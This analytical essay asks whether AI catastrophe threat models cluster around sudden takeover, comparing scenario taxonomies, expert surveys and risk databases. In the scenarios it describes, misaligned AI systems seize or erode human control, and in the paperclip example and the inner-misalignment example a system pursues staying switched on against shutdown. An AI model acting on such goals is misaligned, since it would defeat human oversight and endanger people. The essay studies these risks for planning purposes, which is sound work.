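# Are AI catastrophe threat models clustered around a few vivid scenarios?

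## What it means for threat models to be clustered

Artificial intelligence (AI) has not caused a global catastrophe, so people who study how it might do so rely on threat models instead of case histories. A threat model describes how AI could cause serious harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and the result. Researchers use threat models to choose problems, AI companies use them to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and governments use them when writing rules.

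Critics complain that accounts of AI catastrophe are too similar. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI risk scenarios usually portray a relatively sudden loss of human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly criticises the focus on "abrupt, dire events". If they are right, much of the field's effort may be going into defences against one kind of disaster while other kinds develop unwatched. But "clustered" can mean several things, and some kinds of clustering would not be a problem.

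### Two threat models and the space around them

In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems seize decisive control within a short time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a fictional example in which a single agent drives a short chain of events from start to finish. A developer builds a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, whose goals conflict with what people want. The system creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out.

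In a gradual loss of control, human influence declines over years through many small steps. In the version Kulveit and colleagues describe, no AI system has to plot anything. Firms hand work, and then decisions, to AI because those that keep humans in charge fall behind. Wages and ordinary people's spending shrink as shares of the economy, so people have less influence over it. States that rely on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to their citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

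Either account becomes a scenario, meaning one specific course of events, once somebody fills in details such as which company is involved, which year it happens and which safeguard fails. A well-known example is AI 2027, which traces one path from the AI of 2025 to systems that improve themselves. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), proponents of such detail think it forces critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics answer that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The sceptics are right that this can happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of about 35 percent. But this applies to any detailed story, dramatic or not, so a fair comparison is between the attention a type of scenario receives and the probability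 of the whole type.

The word "threat" can bias the comparison. Chin points out that threat modelling in cybersecurity implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, for a related reason. A definition that required an attacker would exclude gradual decline from any count of scenarios.

A field's or organization's scenario set is the group of scenarios it reasons and plans from. Finding what the set leaves out requires listing the dimensions on which catastrophes differ and a few possible values for each. All combinations of those values form the outcome space. With only two dimensions, speed (sudden or gradual) and the number of AI systems driving the harm (one or many), the space has four cells. Chin's takeover is sudden and driven by one system, while the decline that Kulveit and colleagues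 describe is gradual and driven by many. A set with only those two scenarios leaves out sudden harm from many systems, such as many failing together overnight, and gradual harm from one system, such as one slowly accumulating power.

### Alike, dramatic or over-sampled

Clustering can mean that scenarios share the same values on most dimensions. This matters because different disasters may need different defences. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), misaligned AI, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment need not share causes or safeguards. If a single safeguard would stop ten scenarios, planners can treat them almost as one.

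Gradual catastrophe scenarios can resemble one another, just as takeover scenarios do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues share a template in which feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that economic pressure would spill over into politics and culture and weaken the response. Still, if the field moved half its effort from takeover to scenarios of this kind, the scenarios it studies would vary more in speed but very little more in how humans react.

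Threat models can all be dramatic without being clustered, since drama is a property of each scenario on its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), for example, covers engineered pandemics, automated warfare, accidents inside AI organizations and rogue AI, most of which are dramatic. Takeover scenarios are not always as vivid as their reputation suggests. Chin observes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically do not spell out how disaster would physically happen, and instead hold that it is the default once superintelligence exists.

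The complaint that matters most in practice is that researchers give certain scenarios a larger share of attention than they should. Judging this requires a baseline. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) uses a measured one, comparing causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Among fifteen causes, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of deaths and 7 percent of coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The article does not argue that coverage should match deaths exactly, and calling the measured ratio of 43 excessive takes a further argument about what news is for.

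Attention doesn't always favour extreme scenarios, either. *Betting on the best case*, by Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, compared how often reports by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mention different levels of warming with how probable each level is. Relative to their probability, the reports mentioned 1.5 °C and 2 °C far too often and neglected warming of 3 °C and above, which was likelier and potentially catastrophic. A defender of the panel could accept these counts but argue that coverage should be judged by what governments needed to know rather than by probability, since governments had adopted 1.5 °C and 2 °C as targets.

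### Four baselines

The simplest candidate for a baseline is probability. A type of catastrophe that has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that occurs, given that some AI catastrophe happens, would get a tenth of the attention.

Kasirzadeh lists both probability and expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity, among the accepted meanings of "risk". Two people can therefore agree that takeover is the biggest risk while one means the most likely catastrophe and the other means the one with the highest expected loss. Some researchers rely on severity alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on power-seeking AI because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. An expected-loss argument would also need an estimate of probability.

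There is a formal case for letting stakes guide attention. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, consider a decision-maker who can imagine only a few outcomes before choosing. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they occur would need almost 700,000 of them for an even chance of once considering a one-in-a-million disaster. The sampling rule that minimizes the variance of the resulting estimate is

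q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[ΔU]|

where q(o) is how often to imagine outcome o, p(o) is its probability, Δu(o) is the gain or loss it brings, and E[ΔU] is the average gain or loss. Extreme outcomes therefore come up more often than they happen. The method has a second step, which is easy to forget: when the decision-maker averages the imagined outcomes, each one counts in proportion to p(o)/q(o), which marks the over-sampled ones back down. People seem to do this imperfectly, since Lieder and colleagues also found that the more extreme an event was, the more people overestimated its frequency. A research field runs the same danger if it studies takeover heavily for good reasons and then takes the size of the literature as a sign of how likely takeover is.

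A planner may care less about either quantity than about a scenario's usefulness, meaning whether thinking about it could change what anyone does. In Chin's analysis, the measures against sudden loss of control come early, chiefly halting development as systems approach dangerous levels of automated research, while those against gradual loss come late, in how society absorbs AI and how people without jobs meet their needs. Someone who studied only takeover would miss the late measures. Another takeover scenario that supports the same halt adds little, even if takeover is the most likely catastrophe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that usefulness also depends on the decision. A model good enough for ranking safeguards may be too weak for setting a limit on tolerable risk, which calls for worst-case estimates.

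Coverage is the share of the consistent combinations in the outcome space that a scenario set represents, regardless of their likelihood or severity. It is meant to catch possibilities that everyone forgot. Jackson and colleagues warn that any modelling effort has to pick a narrow subset of scenarios, so its total risk estimate may be only a lower bound on the real risk. They add that there are no objective criteria for when a scenario set is "sufficient".

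### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that AI catastrophes come in four types that do not overlap, and that a sudden takeover would be ten times as bad as any other type. The table gives each type's probability, given that a catastrophe occurs, and its share of published attention.

| Type (all figures invented) | Probability | Attention | Attention ÷ probability | Share of expected loss | Attention ÷ expected loss |
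|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 53% | 1.1 |
| Gradual loss of control | 30% | 20% | 0.7 | 16% | 1.3 |
| Deliberate misuse | 40% | 15% | 0.4 | 21% | 0.7 |
| War over AI | 20% | 5% | 0.3 | 11% | 0.5 |

Takeover's share of researchers' attention is six times its share of the probability. If takeover has a severity of 10 and the three lesser types have a severity of 1, takeover contributes 10 × 10 = 100 units of expected loss and the others contribute 30, 40 and 20. Takeover then accounts for 100/190, or 53 percent, of the total, which is close to its 60 percent share of attention. Gradual loss of control looked neglected when measured by probability, but measured by expected loss it has the largest relative excess of attention in the table. War over AI gets less than its share of attention by either measure.

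The result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If takeover were only three times as bad as the other types, it would account for 25 percent of expected loss, and its share of attention would again look excessive, at 2.4 times its share of expected loss. At 13.5 times as bad, the two shares would match. At a hundred times, takeover would account for 92 percent of expected loss, and researchers would be neglecting it. The result also depends on probability. If takeover's probability were halved to 5 percent and the difference divided proportionally among the other types, its share of expected loss would fall to 34 percent at the original factor of ten. People who agree on every count of published papers can therefore still disagree about whether takeover gets too much attention, and much of that disagreement is about how bad takeover would be.

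Lieder and colleagues' rule instead assigns takeover exactly half of the attention, whether takeover is ten times as bad or a thousand. This is because, with only two levels of loss, the deviations above and below the average have to balance.

Every type receives some attention, so there is no problem with coverage, though dividing the types more finely would probably expose gaps. Judging usefulness would require knowing what the next study of each type might change, which the table doesn't show.

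Types can also overlap, despite the assumption that they don't. Chin describes an AI race that produces an authoritarian regime, which then uses AI in a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Anyone counting scenarios by type has to assign this one to a single type or split it among several, and that choice changes the percentages.

### What can be measured, and what would settle the matter

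Attention is easier to measure than coverage. Researchers can count papers, pages, grants or company tests, as Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of warming, although the different counts may not agree. Measuring coverage first requires choosing the dimensions, which takes judgment, and Chin finds the existing categories of AI catastrophe "fairly subjective".

Estimates of probability rest almost entirely on judgment. Surveys can measure what experts believe, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that opinion on loss of control varies greatly, from people who find it implausible to people who think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues note, nobody can do the same for catastrophes that have not happened. Estimating expected loss has the same problem and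 also requires judging how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. Usefulness can be partly observed, because a planning team can see whether a new scenario changed its plans, but whether the change was an improvement is again a matter of opinion.

The critics' own descriptions are weak evidence of clustering. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh each offer an alternative to the standard picture, which gives them a reason to portray it as uniform. A count would be much stronger evidence if it used a broad sample of scenarios chosen by a rule fixed in advance, if most of them fell in a few cells of the outcome space, and if the same concentration appeared when other researchers chose the dimensions. To show that those cells are also over-sampled, the count would have to exceed more than one baseline for how many scenarios belong there. If the excess disappears under a defensible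 severity ratio, the disagreement is about values, and more counting will not resolve it.

An even spread of scenarios would count against the claim of clustering, and some published work already points that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes diverse loss-of-control scenarios, which can involve one system or many, be accidental or intentional, and include gradual change. The four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues set out in 2023 were already broad. These lists refute the strong claim that the field can imagine only takeover, but they are weaker evidence about what researchers work on. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that loss-of-control scenarios differ in speed and severity, but its section on them covers only severe cases in which AI systems actively undermine control. It covers passive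 over-reliance only partly, under human autonomy.

The most helpful evidence about companies is largely not public. Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, and some of these include "threat scenarios" for each catastrophic outcome. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes among its criteria that a company should also publish the risk models it did not prioritize. With that information, an outsider could tell whether a company had considered many kinds of catastrophe and deliberately chosen a few, or had only ever thought of those few.

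## The ways AI catastrophes can differ

How varied a set of scenarios looks depends on the features used to sort it. Researchers have published several competing lists of features for different purposes, such as comparing takeover scenarios or matching risks to safeguards, so each list separates some catastrophes and groups others together.

### Speed, number and alignment

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, or whether AI capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, which covers the unwanted goals the systems pursue and how they acquired them. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards the wrong target and it learns that target. For example, a system trained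 to reduce reported crime might stop people from reporting it. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as staying switched on.

Speed here means how fast AI progresses, and the disaster can unfold at a different pace. In the story Flash Economy, several systems become superintelligent within months, but people first enjoy a year of plenty. They die out later, as the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Another of the seven stories counts as slow because capabilities rise gradually for years, but the takeover comes suddenly, when a crisis sets off a rapid cascade of automation failures and people never regain control.

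The seven stories cover all four combinations of speed (slow or fast) and number of AI systems (one or many). Four stories combine slow progress with many systems, and the other three combinations have one story each. A fast takeover by a single system, the scenario the field supposedly fixates on, is only one of the seven. This is weak evidence against clustering, because Clarke and Martin picked prominent stories rather than a representative sample, and one story can receive far more attention than the other six.

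The variables also apply only to takeover, which Clarke and Martin define as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. This excludes a dictator with obedient AI and a war between states over AI. The three variables don't cover what happens to people either, who may survive without much control in one of the slow stories and die out in another.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

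Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her main example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. In it, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

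She illustrates accumulative risk with a "perfect storm" set in 2040, when AI agents and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. By then, propaganda tailored to each person has degraded public debate, and each successful manipulation makes people easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a China-centred one.

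In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to work together to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow as conditions become less stable, and the failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilization may never recover.

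So her example of accumulative risk ends abruptly. Whether the catastrophe seems gradual or sudden depends on whether one looks at the decades before the blackout or the weeks after it. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control follows the same pattern. Automated trading took years to spread through financial markets, and then in the Flash Crash of May 2010 leading US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The decline Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such trigger, so "gradual" covers at least two quite different kinds of disaster.

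Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk by where the disruption starts (one superintelligent system or many lesser ones), how it spreads (through nearly everything or through particular sectors) and how it develops (by immediate acceleration or by slow interaction). If these three features were treated separately, there would be eight possible combinations, and her categories cover two. Mixed cases, such as a single system that gains power slowly, fit neither.

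These omissions matter because she matches each category to a form of governance. She proposes central control for decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies for accumulative risk, each monitoring one sector and sharing what it finds. She recommends using both, which would help with some of the mixed cases. But using her categories as a checklist would not prompt a planner to consider those cases.

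### Seven dimensions

Chin separates such packages into seven dimensions. The table gives the values for two of the six risks that Chin analyses. "Variable" means that a risk has no characteristic value on that dimension.

| Dimension | What it records | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is deliberate or accidental | Variable | Unintentional |
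| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both together bring the harm about | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or interact through feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
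| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to outsiders | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

Order and linearity are easy to confuse. Mass unemployment caused by automation is a first-order effect, and if the unemployed then bring down the government, that is a second-order effect. A first-order effect can still be non-linear, as when one trading program's sales trigger sales by others.

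Sudden and gradual loss of control have clearly opposed values on only two dimensions, polarity and linearity. The scheme has no dimension for speed, even though the names of the two risks refer to it. It also leaves out severity and reversibility, which Chin lists among the dimensions that earlier researchers proposed. As a result, an AI that deliberately takes over the world can receive the same seven values as one that deliberately attacks a power grid: intentional, competent, AI-driven, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order. "Internalized" is an odd value for a takeover that ends in human extinction, since nearly all the victims would have had nothing to do with the AI.

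Chin's scheme is meant to help identify safeguards, which explains some of these choices. Each value suggests particular safeguards, such as identity checks on customers where harm is intentional, or maps of how agents interact where several are involved. An AI company can use the scheme to choose safeguards without knowing how many people would die.

Measuring coverage requires stricter coding. Six dimensions with two values and one with three give 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations, before removing any contradictory ones. If "variable" means that a risk can take any value on that dimension, gradual loss of control, as coded in the table above, covers 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. But Chin's own summary table codes the same risk as competent and first-order, which leaves only 3. Changing those two entries reduces the six risks' total coverage from 40 combinations to 31, or from 21 percent to 16 percent.

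### Where a catastrophe ends

Unlike these schemes, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* systematically sorts catastrophes by what is left afterwards. A disruption caused by AI is not existential if people recover from it, even if it is terrible. Existential catastrophe covers several possible outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, they lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may live in comfort. In extinction, no humans remain.

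AI catastrophes can differ in their effects on biological survival, the capacities of civilization, and human agency, so they don't fit on a single scale from mild to severe. For example, a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, and the few survivors of an enormous disaster might still be able to rebuild. The outcomes can also overlap. If planners gave collapse, disempowerment and extinction a 5 percent probability each (invented figures), the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent.

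The claim that a collapse would be permanent needs its own evidence, because temporary and permanent collapses can look the same at first. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Under the endpoint scheme, her perfect storm could count as either recoverable disruption or irreversible collapse until someone explains why rebuilding would fail.

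The paper also splits the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Let E be the event that at least one of the three permanent endpoints occurs, C a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and Q the probability of avoiding every permanent endpoint if C happens. Then P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C). The last term covers existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as a slow and comfortable slide into powerlessness. With invented numbers, if P(C) is 10 percent, Q is 80 percent and the last term is 3 percent, then P(E) is 2 + 3 = 5 percent. More than half of that risk involves no civilization-scale catastrophe, so a planner who started by listing disasters would miss it.

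Emergency planners may want a simpler division. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, then divides the recoverable cases into accidents and conflicts with a hostile AI. Recoverable cases need plans for containment and recovery. No response would help in the impossible cases, but societies that make themselves more resilient in advance may be able to turn an impossible case into a recoverable one. A scenario writer who marks a takeover as unrecoverable is therefore also making an assumption about how well people prepared.

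### Three scenarios, sorted twice

We can compare the paperclip maximizer and Flash Economy with Production Web, another story Clarke and Martin examined. In it, firms deploy AI systems trained to maximize output. Over several years, the systems link up into an economy that people no longer control, which eventually uses up the resources people need to live.

| Scenario | Speed of AI progress | Number of systems | Alignment | Endpoint |
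|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Sudden | One | Outer misalignment | Extinction |
| Flash Economy | Sudden | Many | Outer misalignment | Extinction |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer misalignment | Extinction |

Two people could read these three scenarios correctly and still disagree about whether they cluster. Someone who sorted them by endpoint would put all three in one cell and report extreme clustering, while someone who used Clarke and Martin's variables would put each in its own cell and report none.

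Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe both build up gradually through many systems, so sorting scenarios by speed and number of systems would group them together. Sorting by endpoint would separate them, because the perfect storm threatens to destroy civilization, while the decline leaves it running without human direction.

Both ways of sorting the scenarios are valid, but one can be more useful for a given decision. For someone deciding where to intervene, the three extinction stories are very different. A single laboratory could refuse to build the paperclip maximizer but could not prevent Production Web on its own, though governments would have years to notice it. For someone deciding whether to store seeds and technical manuals for survivors, the three stories are the same because nobody survives, and the perfect storm is the scenario that matters.

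### Choosing the dimensions

If the answer can depend on which dimensions researchers choose, they should choose them before looking at the scenarios they intend to count. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the dimensions, perhaps without noticing, until the set looks as clustered or as varied as they expected. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, commit to their axes in advance for a similar reason. Clarke and Martin instead picked variables because they separated the seven stories. That was sensible for explaining the stories, but it makes the spread across their cells weak evidence of how varied the wider literature is. Chin's spread is weak evidence too, because Chin included three of the six risks partly for their distinct combinations of values.

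Researchers also need to set the coding rules in advance, including what counts as "sudden" and whether the word applies to AI progress, the build-up or the final collapse. Having two people code each scenario separately would expose discrepancies like the one between Chin's text and summary table.

Dimensions should also be independent, so that knowing a scenario's value on one does not settle its value on another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots twelve loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent, but the stories gave too little detail to measure persistence separately, so the team used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both axes,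 and the graph shows only one dimension. Their method also excludes human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which removes one of the main alternatives to sudden takeover before any scenarios are counted.

The choice of scale also affects how clustered the scenarios look. The graph's damage scale is logarithmic and runs from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion. The least damaging scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, so all twelve fall in the top third. If the scale began at $1 billion, that scenario would score 26 and the twelve would look well spread out.

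Overlap between dimensions can be harder to spot when they are described in words than when they are measured in numbers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, collects several ways of dividing up loss of control. It can be active, with AI undermining human control, or passive, with people ceasing to exercise oversight. It can also be intentional or unintentional, and quick or accumulative. These three distinctions give eight combinations, but people usually drift out of overseeing AI slowly and without meaning to, so most passive scenarios would be classed as passive, unintentional and accumulative. Counting scenarios would then show clustering that results from how the categories were defined. One check is to try writing a one-sentence scenario for every pair of values from different dimensions.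 If nobody can write one for a particular pair, the two dimensions may be measuring the same thing.

Finally, at least one dimension should be a feature that the best-known stories all share, because varying it can reveal scenarios they miss. Clarke and Martin noticed that the AI systems in all seven of their stories are generally capable and pursue long-term plans of their own. They left both features out of their three main variables because shared features don't distinguish the stories. When they later relaxed the assumption of general ability, they arrived at a new scenario in which a fairly narrow system takes over because it is exceptionally good at one thing, such as manipulating people.

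Researchers can look for such constants in the famous stories and still fix the dimensions in advance, if they use those stories to choose the dimensions and then count a different, larger sample. Place is a good candidate for a dimension. Stix and colleagues found that most of the literature assumes loss of control would happen in the United States, and a catastrophe that began elsewhere would involve different laws, companies and emergency services. Another candidate is how people react. Jedlička argues that the approach of advanced AI would set off political movements and counter-movements, and that countries would adopt the technology at different speeds. If the possible values were "people go along", "people resist" and "countries split", both of the leading gradual accounts would fall under the first, leaving the other two empty.

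## Which scenarios the AI risk literature describes

Researchers have counted AI risks on a large scale, but mostly by counting the entries in existing lists. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted every risk from a collection of documents that classify AI risks and sorted them into a common scheme. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks, ranging from plagiarism to pandemics. The repository is good evidence of how broad the field's checklists are, but much weaker evidence of which catastrophe scenarios researchers work through in detail.

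### What the lists contain

Database searches, reference lists and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from each decision which records to show next, and stopped when relevant records no longer appeared. The team kept 43 documents. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122, and the team accepted 31.

The table gives the share of documents that mention each of the scheme's seven domains and 24 subdomains, with some names shortened.

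| Domain | Share of documents | Subdomains and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; power centralization 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
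| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud and scams 37% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy 56%; security vulnerabilities in AI systems 34% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance and unsafe use 33% |
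| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information 37%; loss of a shared sense of reality 16% |

AI pursuing its own goals, the closest match to takeover, appears in about half of the documents. More of them mention weapons or unfair discrimination, so takeover does not dominate these lists. Loss of human agency, the closest match to gradual loss of control, appears in about a third of the documents. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20, so a planner who relied on a single list would usually miss most of the subdomains.

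Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, attributing 42 percent to AI systems, 38 percent to people, and the rest to interaction between the two or to an unclear source. The most common combination, at 18 percent, was people deliberately causing harm with AI that was already in use. AI systems deliberately causing harm, as they would in a takeover, accounted for at most about a tenth of the risks.

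Neither way of sorting risks captures how quickly a catastrophe unfolds. The scheme's "timing" category only separates risks that arise before an AI system's release from those that arise afterwards, so a document that describes takeover in a day and one that describes decline over 30 years could get identical codes. A passing mention of a risk also counts as much as a whole chapter on it.

The rules for choosing documents matter even more. The team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents about only one category of risk, along with book chapters, commentaries and editorials. Those rules would exclude many of the best-known accounts of takeover and gradual decline. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and Chin's paper are among the 74 documents because both cover several risks. A search limited to broad classifications will find broad lists of risks, whatever the rest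 of the field is writing about.

The gaps are more informative, since even authors who were trying to be comprehensive left these topics out. Only two documents mention AI welfare, and five mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems fail to coordinate, fight or collude with one another. Yet *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked near the top. Multi-agent risks seem more likely to be rare in lists because they became plausible after the lists were written than because authors judged them minor.

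### What experts expect

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

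- One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. This is the scenario most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. This is part one of Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019).
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. This is part two of the same essay.
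- Developments in AI lead to, or worsen, a war between humans.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

No scenario dominated the responses, with a median probability of between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "something else". Individual respondents disagreed sharply. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

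Many respondents must have divided their probability among several answers. Six equal groups, each certain of a different answer, would also have produced similar averages, but the average distance from the mean would then have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points.

The median respondent still gave a combined 50 percent to the three scenarios from Bostrom and Christiano, which all involve misaligned AI taking or eroding control. But 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the version with a single, fast-rising system since entering the field. The researchers suggest that some may simply have come to think another catastrophe would happen first.

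Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also wrote that this scenario "has received far more scrutiny than the others". They offered this as an observation and did not count anything. If they were right, researchers were giving the scenario more attention than was proportionate to their own probabilities. The "something else" answer is better evidence of a gap between attention and probability, because it had the highest median even though most of the scenarios described under it had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on the named scenarios, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

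The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is old, and a reader found a flaw in it. Its definition of an AI catastrophe was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if one had been built. In replies to comments, the researchers said they had meant to include such cases but conceded that respondents might not have read the definition that way. They advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

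Five years later, a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), again found no single dominant worry. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the Repository's 24 subdomains, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective measures.

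These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Same, with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
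| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are nearly equal. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic harm. Even with safeguards, none fell below 5 percent.

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

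The categories are too coarse to show that experts do not share the supposed fixation on takeover. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misaligned AI or accident, so experts who rated it highly could have feared a takeover or terrorists using a chatbot. The separate category for AI pursuing its own goals got about 17 percent, or 9 percent with safeguards. False information got less, although it ranked among the top five for average severity.

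The threshold for catastrophe is also low compared with other threat models in this field. A financial loss of $100 billion falls in the same top level as human extinction. The team first set the line at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already do more damage than that each year. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the threshold than a slow social change, and a five-year limit makes this worse. Someone who thought gradual loss of control was almost certain by 2060 could still give it a low score.

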